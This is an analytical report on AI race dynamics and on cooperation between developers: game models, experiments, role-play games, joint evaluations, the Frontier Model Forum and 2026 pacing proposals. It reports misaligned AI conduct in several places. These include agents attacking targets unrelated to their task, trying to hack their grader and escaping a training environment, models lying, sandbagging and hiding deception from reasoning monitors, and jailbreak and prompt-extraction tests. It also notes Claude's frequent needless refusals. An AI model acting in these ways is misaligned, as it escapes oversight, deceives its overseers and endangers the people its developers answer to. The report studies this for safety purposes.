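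When fast developers move at 1.5 times the speed of careful ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because the developers would all be better off being careful but end up going fast anyway. The zone contains both games from the start of the report. Up to a risk of 67%, a developer with a careful rival gains more by going fast than by being careful and sharing the prize, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78% it is a stag hunt, and enough trust could make care the better choice.

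At risks below 33%, letting everyone go fast is the better outcome in the model, and safety rules are harmful. A 25% risk, the top of Amodei's range for AI destroying humanity, would fall in that zone, which is a good reason not to apply the thresholds directly to AGI. The most a developer can lose in the model is its winnings. Han and colleagues got similar results when the developers shared the loss, but they measured welfare by what the developers earned, so harm to everyone else didn't count.

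In longer races, developers earn more from each round than from the distant prize, and customers or regulators have time to notice carelessness. Careful strategies then do much better, including one that starts carefully and then copies the rival's last move. This supports both the idea that repetition helps cooperation and the worry that it won't help if AGI is close.

Most developers compete more with some rivals than with others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each one competed with its neighbours and copied those that did well. The network made almost no difference when all the developers had the same number of neighbours. But when a few had far more connections than the rest, careless development became much less common in short races, because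 the well-connected developers tended to be careful and others copied them. Forcing a few of these hubs to be careful had an even larger effect.

This somewhat supports the argument from links, since a careful company in a central position might set an example. But the effect nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, so the hubs' influence seems to have come from their larger total earnings. The links in the simulation also represented rivalries and chances to copy, not shared investors or former colleagues. We can learn little about a frontier with three leading companies from a network of a thousand developers.

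All these models take the rewards of racing as given, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute those rewards in *Against racing to AGI*. They set out the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of an AGI race between countries seem to have in mind, and argue that it overstates the value of winning. In their view, the winner might not be able to dominate the others, and racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and the loss of control over the winner's own AI. They concede that racing may be warranted if a rival is certain to race, which makes their alternative look like a stag hunt.

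### Five factors that favour cooperation

The two-developer game earlier illustrated the five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation. In practice they might look like this:

- **High trust:** a company opens its safety testing to outsiders, so its rivals have better reason to expect care from it.
- **Shared upside:** customers who trust AI more after years without a serious accident buy more of it from everyone.
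- **Low exposure:** a developer that delays a release by three months keeps most of its customers because they have signed long contracts.
- **Low advantage:** a regulator fines any developer that skips the agreed tests, which takes away most of what it gained by skipping them.
- **Shared downside:** courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, so a race in which everyone cuts corners is expensive for all of them.

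In the Armstrong model, enmity increases exposure, because it makes losing to a rival worse.

The factors also affect one another, so a single disagreement about risk can hurt cooperation through trust, exposure and advantage at once. If one company thinks the dangers are exaggerated, it sees less harm in going fast. More cautious companies then trust it less and have more to fear if it wins.

Both trust and distrust can also be self-reinforcing. A company that visibly loses faith in a rival gives that rival a reason to lose faith in return. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend a degree of forgiveness, so that one mistake or misunderstanding doesn't lead to escalating distrust.

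### People playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people respond to a rival's carelessness with their own. It paired people online to play rival technology companies and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points.

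A player who won the race after making unsafe moves could lose all their points, but the losers faced no such risk. The chance of this loss was proportional to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had made half their moves unsafe had a 45% chance of losing their points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players took about as many risks with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and a separate test of how much people liked gambling did not predict how they would play. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and calculated that 56% of moves in the first five rounds were unsafe.

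The rival's last move mattered more. In the fullest analysis, when the race was level and a player had last played safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. People behaved like the copying strategy in the simulations, which suggests that a single careless developer could lead others to act unsafely too.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead took fewer risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also describes players who, like their rival, had played safe in the previous round. For players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat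 the experiment before anyone relies on them.

The theory fitted the players' behaviour only loosely. At its standard settings, a simulation in which players copy each other's strategies predicts unsafe moves 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Real people showed no such switch, and the simulation came close to their behaviour only when the researchers made it much noisier, so that players often copied strategies that earned less. Exact thresholds such as Han's 33% and 78% are therefore unlikely to describe real companies well.

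Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. Risky choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI disaster would harm people who never joined the race. The players were also online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, who ran their imaginary companies for only a few minutes. The experiment didn't test agreements, inspections or penalties, which might make cooperation work.

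### Language models playing the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to AI language models. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' shares of unsafe moves differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

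People varied widely, while most models repeated a few patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the common patterns. These results do not rank the models or their makers by how responsible they are.

In races with three to five players, a short description of the company's executive could affect GPT-5-nano's choices more than the race did. While in the lead, the model made unsafe moves 6% of the time when playing a cautious executive and 63% of the time when playing a risk-loving one. Without any description, it took more risks when behind, as people seemed to do, but as the risk-loving executive it took more when ahead. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, so these games neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous.

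It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Its play also changed when they described the same game with different labels and stories. They didn't run the full test on the models in the table, and stronger models may well do better. But if a model can't keep track of who is ahead, its play is poor evidence of how real companies respond to falling behind.

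### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises allow the bargaining that these experiments left out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the race to very advanced AI, between September 2020 and July 2024, and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Usually 8 to 12 people took part, in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team could take two policy actions of almost any kind, such as proposing a treaty or spying on a rival. It also divided its research effort between new capabilities and safety. Teams committed to their moves before learning what the others had done, and could keep some moves secret. A facilitator decided what happened,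 often by rolling dice. If a team deployed the most advanced AI, another roll determined whether it was safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that agreements to slow down or build advanced AI together arose in only a "few" games, but they don't give a number. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Even so, at least one team usually cheated, and it was one with a lot of research capacity.

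No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance doesn't explain the teams' choices. Players representing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but some then neglected it until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

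Players found it easier to cooperate when they had to give up less. Companies sometimes coordinated their safety research, and players often set up joint organisations midway through a game, such as an industry body for AI safety. Some teams also paused development before they reached AGI, which frequently led to a better outcome. But players became less willing to cooperate as they got closer to AGI.

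Several things broke agreements or prevented them:

- Secret research let a team sign a treaty and carry on regardless.
- Teams stole each other's models and research, sometimes on the last turn, which could suddenly close a wide gap.
- An American election could bring in a president who abandoned the previous one's promises.
- Governments that started to negotiate late had too little time to agree on terms that satisfied both sides.
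- The side that was losing feared permanent domination, and in quite a few games it attacked to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

In these games, location both helped and hindered cooperation. American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. This made cooperation easier within each country, although the American companies often deceived their own government. It also split the world into two hostile blocs. Having most developers in allied countries would make it easier for them to cooperate but might worsen the division between the blocs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement that each side could keep its own system of government, whichever side built AGI first.

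The 43 games are weaker evidence than they may seem. Three of the four authors designed the exercise, ran it, judged the players' moves and then summarised the games from memory, with written records for only 17. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so the behaviour of "China" shows how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. In the games, "China" was at least as diligent about safety as the American government and more diligent than the companies.

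The format of these games encourages a dramatic finish. Each team has its own victory conditions, the workshop has to end on time, and nobody has to live with the outcome. Players therefore have little to lose by cheating on the last turn, whereas a real company would still face its rivals, customers and regulators afterwards. No team in these games gave up the final prize. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks shows that a real developer can do something similar, although a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice.

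Gruetzemacher and colleagues also excluded the games from 2023 onwards that gave players a "policy tree" of ways to govern advanced AI. Players in the older games often struggled to think of effective policies, so the newer games could show whether cooperation failed because the teams didn't want it or because they didn't know how to arrange it.

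## Where developers have already cooperated

Players in those games found it easiest to cooperate on safety research and joint organisations, and real developers have cooperated in much the same areas. Their joint research predates most of today's competition. In 2016, Amodei and two colleagues at Google Brain wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Schulman of OpenAI and two academics. The paper described five kinds of accident that AI systems could cause, using the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw one. The following year, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers worked together on training AI systems on people's judgements. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare short video clips about 900 times.

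Neither company sold a chatbot at the time, so they gave up little by publishing. Researchers at rival companies still write papers together. In 2025, staff of several developers jointly described reading a model's written reasoning as an effective but fragile way to spot deception (OpenAI, 2025). A joint paper doesn't commit the researchers' employers to anything, but some later cooperation has required more of them.

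### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI published its findings on 27 August with a link to Anthropic's.

All of these models were already on sale. OpenAI used Claude through Anthropic's public API, the interface through which software developers pay to use a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, because those safeguards would have interfered with the tests. This did not change whatever caution the models had learned in training, which the testers mainly wanted to measure.

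OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and tests for scheming, which here covers lying, cheating on a task and deliberately underperforming.

| Test | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
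| Facts from memory | Asked about people and other topics without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 answered more but also made more errors |
| Scheming | Ran 13 stressful scenarios 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic learned of some specific faults it could work on. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful questions phrased in the past tense. For example, they would explain which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective historically, whereas o3 and o4-mini resisted that question. Claude's frequent refusals also had limited benefit, since in one of the factual tests the Claude models were about as accurate as o3 when they did answer.

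More worryingly, Opus 4's written reasoning often avoided words associated with deception even when the model went on to deceive. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning was usually explicit about it, which made the lie easier to catch. Anthropic would want to know this about Opus 4 before relying on Claude's reasoning to reveal its intentions.

OpenAI learned less. Anthropic's tests showed that OpenAI's models needed to improve in several areas, but OpenAI wrote that these "generally align with our own active research priorities". They included sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and helping users who wanted to do harm. VentureBeat reported that both companies found GPT-4.1 and similar chat models susceptible to misuse. OpenAI did find it useful to see its models tested for things it hadn't thought of, such as whether a model would become a whistleblower.

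The results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI had developed many of the tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so the tests may have been easier for Claude. The automatic grader also made many mistakes, particularly about Claude. It sometimes counted a polite redirection as a failure because the model hadn't bluntly refused. After checking the grading by hand, OpenAI's researchers concluded that such errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on the 60 questions.

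That correction is slight evidence of good faith, since OpenAI could have published the raw scores and let its competitor look worse. It also shows a risk of rivals testing each other's models. A company with a faulty grader could mistakenly report that another company's model was unsafe, and the other company might not believe the mistake was honest.

Neither company gave up much. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so when the results came out it could present many of its models' faults as problems it had already reduced. The exercise did little to end the companies' disputes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that month, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

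### The second round that didn't happen

OpenAI hoped the exercise would be a model for the industry. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said such collaboration was increasingly important now that AI was entering a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But there is no public record of the two companies repeating it.

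OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal in 2026 to stress-test each other's AI, as The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have had API access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies drew up contracts but then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

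One of Ehsan's two possible explanations is that testing shows a competitor a model's abilities and weaknesses and provides the raw material for distillation. This seems a weak explanation for why this deal failed, because any paying customer could already question the released models. The risk would matter far more for unreleased models.

The other explanation is legal liability. Suppose Anthropic warns OpenAI in writing that a model helps people make weapons, OpenAI keeps selling it, and someone then uses it in an attack. The victims' lawyers could use the warning to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. A company that never agreed to the tests would have no such document. Ehsan concludes that a voluntary scheme is unstable and that a rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that liability stopped the deal.

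Elon Musk had made the same point about liability, though he still wanted rivals to test each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that in July he suggested leading developers should at least hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. By September he was proposing that each company open its new models to its competitors before release. According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk responded to the worry about copying by saying that the companies could inspect the testers' logs, since anyone trying to distil a model would leave a trace. He also wanted the companies to publish their testing tools. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

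Musk's plan would have gone well beyond the 2025 exercise. Testing before release gives a company time to fix a fault or hold the model back. But it also lets a rival learn what is coming, and inspecting the logs would not prevent this. In the race models, this knowledge can make a close competitor try harder to catch up.

OpenAI has since opened up more to testers who don't sell a competing model. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

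Using an outside assessor may well be better for safety than asking Anthropic to do the job. OpenAI has less reason to hide things from an assessor than from a competitor. An assessor that worked inside several companies could also tell each of them whether the others were being careful, without passing on their secrets. But the companies would have to trust the assessor, and their own staff would get less practice working together.

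### The Frontier Model Forum

The most permanent form of cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, a few days after promising the White House that they would share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. In its first year, the four founders and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to a separate fund for outside safety research.

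In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. Working out its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers had taken about a year. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data
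- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own

News about capabilities is the most sensitive of these for competitors, because it can show how far ahead a company is. The Forum limits the category to abilities that could cause large-scale harm. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the same general improvement may make a model better at both hacking and ordinary programming.

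The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used it to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask, such as how a virus spreads between cells.

The Forum has also worked on common standards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it proposed dividing the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted experts, and one for the company alone. It also described an emerging consensus on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. If the members apply the same threshold, a careful company is less likely to lose customers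 by being the only one to add safeguards. However, the Forum only gives guidance, so a company could ignore the threshold without breaking any rule.

Sharing is also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Voluntary sharing creates a free-rider problem. Suppose each of six members discovers one jailbreak. A member that shares its discovery loses 1 point in staff time and advantage, and each of the other five gains 2 points from the warning. If everyone shares, each member ends up with 9 points. A member that withholds its discovery while the others share gets 10.

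Repetition should solve this fairly easily. If the others responded by sharing nothing from then on, the quiet member would gain 1 point once and lose 9 points in every later round. Sharing is then at least as good as staying quiet if the chance of another round is at least one in ten, compared with one in three in the earlier careful-or-fast game. But the other members can't easily tell whether a company that reports nothing is withholding something or has discovered nothing. Outsiders know even less, since the Forum's update gives examples of what members have shared but not how much each contributed.

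### Cooperation against copying

Members also have a motive for sharing that has little to do with safety. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* reports that the leading American developers are working together against distillation by outsiders. It says a copy can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. OpenAI has complained to American lawmakers that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, and Google has warned of a growing number of such attacks on Gemini.

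Copying is partly a safety problem, because a distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies would want to stop it even if it were safe, since it lets cheaper competitors take their customers. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a loss to make AI safer. It is better evidence that rivals can share sensitive information about attacks when they face the same outside attackers.

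It could also make the Forum harder to expand. Musk's AI company and the Chinese developers were not among the six members above. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and warnings about jailbreaks would be useful to DeepSeek or Moonshot too. But the American companies are unlikely to be open with developers they accuse of stealing from them, and the Chinese developers have little reason to trust a group whose members treat them as a threat.

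### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematical methods that protect private messages, payments and passwords. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to make public and when. On 2 December, before either company went public, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the National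 Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

In their own statement, the companies said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that corrects a coding mistake won't fix them. They also said the flaws don't affect the American government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the vulnerable algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

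OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their plans together for moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards. Both had expected to take several more years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their AI found the flaws behind NSA warning* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the shared deadline.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could take credit without endangering anyone. Publishing the December methods, however, could have helped criminals and foreign intelligence services.

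Both companies had something to lose by keeping quiet. A new attack on the internet's cryptography would be one of the most impressive results an AI company could show, and OpenAI's dispute with Buckmaster over the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much credit can matter. Withholding the dates also let the companies avoid a public argument about who was first, but they may instead have done it because dates could help others judge how quickly the newest models can find such flaws.

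However, the circumstances were unusually favourable. Each company had found the flaws independently, so neither had to share a secret with its rival. Their cooperation would have been more impressive if only one had found the flaws and then warned the other. The government was also in close contact with both companies, which made it easier to agree on what to say.

The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as becoming "the private holding" of two companies and some officials. It is reasonable to object to this secrecy, because everyone else has to take their word that the danger is not immediate. The secrecy is also temporary. As the companies point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so somebody else may find the same flaws.

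### What made cooperation possible

The joint evaluation, the Forum and the cryptography statement put quite different demands on the companies:

| | Joint evaluation | Forum's information sharing | Cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each company | Staff time and some embarrassment | Fees, staff time and private knowledge of attacks | A rushed change of systems and less scientific credit |
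| Competitive sensitivity | Fairly low, since the models were already on sale | Higher, especially for news about capabilities | Low between the two, since both had made discoveries |
| Common outside threat | Little | Hackers, terrorists and copiers | Criminals and foreign states |
| Who could check compliance | Each company, and partly the public through the published results | Other members in part, outsiders hardly at all | Governments in part, and anyone for public servers |

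The cryptography statement probably required the most expensive change, but it gave companies little reason to cheat. If Anthropic replaces its encryption and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI saves some money but leaves its own systems exposed. This is neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt described earlier, because each company is better off replacing its encryption whatever the other does. Delaying training is different, because a company that refuses to join gains on those that do.

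Part of the promise is also easy to check. Anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption methods they offer, so journalists will be able to tell in mid-2027 whether the companies have changed those methods. They won't be able to see the internal systems or tell whether either company is quietly using its unreleased models to look for more weaknesses.

A common outside threat helps developers cooperate. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, signed a letter calling for "collective action" and warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Competitors can agree to this easily because the threat comes from someone else. When the danger is that a developer's own next model might escape its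 control, reducing that danger may require the developer to give up its lead.

The joint evaluation is the exception, because the two companies were examining each other's products rather than acting against an outside enemy. That made it the best test of whether they would accept scrutiny from a competitor. They accepted it once, for models already on sale, and the attempt to make the arrangement a binding contract failed.

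### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Duettmann and colleagues recommended in 2018 that developers start with low-stakes issues and build up to harder ones. The Forum has developed roughly this way. Its members first made a general promise to exchange information, then signed an agreement, used it, and wrote guidance based on it. They now have secure channels and legal rules for talking to each other, including protections for trade secrets and safeguards against breaking antitrust law. The next group of companies that wants to share a warning won't have to spend a year working these out.

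Cooperation shows other signs of progress. After the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI recommended more standard testing tools to make later rounds easier. By September 2026 it was working on safety measures with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The December cryptography statement included a common deadline, which none of the two companies' earlier joint work had.

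But the small steps may not have caused the larger ones. AI also became much more dangerous over the same period. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the companies might have started talking about safety that autumn even if they had never tested each other's models.

Small acts of cooperation don't seem to have built much trust between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have done the most together. About six months after they published their joint evaluation, Amodei accused Altman of lying about the Pentagon deal. Their proposed second round of tests would have been more formal than the first, but it still wouldn't have covered unreleased models. There is also little evidence that the earlier partnership between OpenAI and DeepMind lasted. In the Intelligence Rising games, players often set up joint safety organisations and then became less cooperative as AGI approached.

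Some people fear that small steps could replace larger ones. A company that belongs to a safety forum can point to its membership when lawmakers ask why they shouldn't regulate it. Musk has been fairly open about this advantage. He compared testing by rivals to the film rating system, which Hollywood set up under pressure from government censors, and he wants the government to step in only as a last resort. Ehsan adds that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other's models, which would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market but wouldn't make AI much safer.

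There is little evidence for this fear so far. Nobody has identified a larger commitment that a developer refused because it had already made a smaller one. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the longest record of working together, also endorsed the July letter about slowing down. Meta belongs to the same Forum, but Zuckerberg complained that day about his rivals' talk of doom. Forum membership seems to have little effect on whether a company wants to go further.

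The small steps have probably done more to make a larger agreement practical than to make the companies want one. That could still be valuable, because late negotiations in the role-play games sometimes ran out of time. Companies that already have secure channels, tested rules for sharing and a draft contract for examining each other's models could move faster.

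## Attempts in 2026 to agree on a slower pace

The joint evaluation, the Forum and the cryptography statement left every developer free to improve its models as fast as it could. In 2026 the leading American companies began to discuss accepting some limits on that pace.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

The Anthropic Institute, which publishes Anthropic's research on how AI will affect society, made an early offer. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, it said that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same.

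An offer like this could work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone isn't enough. Suppose developer A binds itself to copy whatever B does. B can no longer get 4 points by going fast against a careful rival, because A will go fast too. B now gets 3 points if it is careful and 1 point if it goes fast.

This holds only if A can see what B is doing. Suppose B gets 4 until A notices that B has gone fast, and 1 afterwards. If A notices after a fraction *f* of the race, B averages 4*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 3*f*. Care is still better for B if *f* is below two thirds. If B could finish the race before A noticed, the offer would achieve nothing. The developers would also need a common starting date, or each could wait for the others.

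### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the July staff letter. He had thought earlier calls for a pause, going back to 2023, made little sense because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. In his view, studying their dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

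Amodei changed his mind because AI progress had sped up since the summer and because of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

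Each step of his plan needs more people to agree than the one before:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
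3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't slow anyone down.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Hassabis did too, and all three replied on the day it came out. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. This makes the speed of the replies less impressive, since Altman and Hassabis probably had a fair idea of what Amodei thought before he published the essay. Praising it also didn't commit any of them to a limit. The talks are better evidence of cooperation, but the companies published no terms.

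The first step did spread. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocates similar steps across the industry. The companies could let evaluators in without a contract because a developer that does so loses little if its rivals refuse.

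### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month, Reuters reported on 28 September. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer.

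OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Only the pause in training directly slowed development, because a company that withholds a finished model from release can still use it internally. If AI progress is speeding up because models help to build their successors, internal use is the main thing to slow.

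Anthropic delayed its next generation of models by moving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for these models than it had at the time. Anthropic planned to use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, as Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, and this may matter more than the delay.

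Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. They think their model underestimates the effect, but not by much.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but not the research behind it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a sixth over a year, they would cut it by about a fifth in six weeks. A run started in January would then produce a better model than one started in November on the same computers, making up for part of the delay.

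Lifland and colleagues expect more from another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day period. Amodei suggests that the law should initially require perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
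|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period delays the automation of research by roughly its own length, because it keeps the newest model from being used to speed up that research. These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer period also rests on the generous assumption that companies would wait after every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

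The low estimate for the training delay also affects how much credit Anthropic should get. If six weeks without pretraining slows progress by only a few days, Anthropic may lose much less than six weeks of its lead. But Anthropic didn't delay the run mainly to postpone dangerous capabilities. Improving security before training makes sense regardless of how it affects when AI becomes dangerous, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet.

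### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

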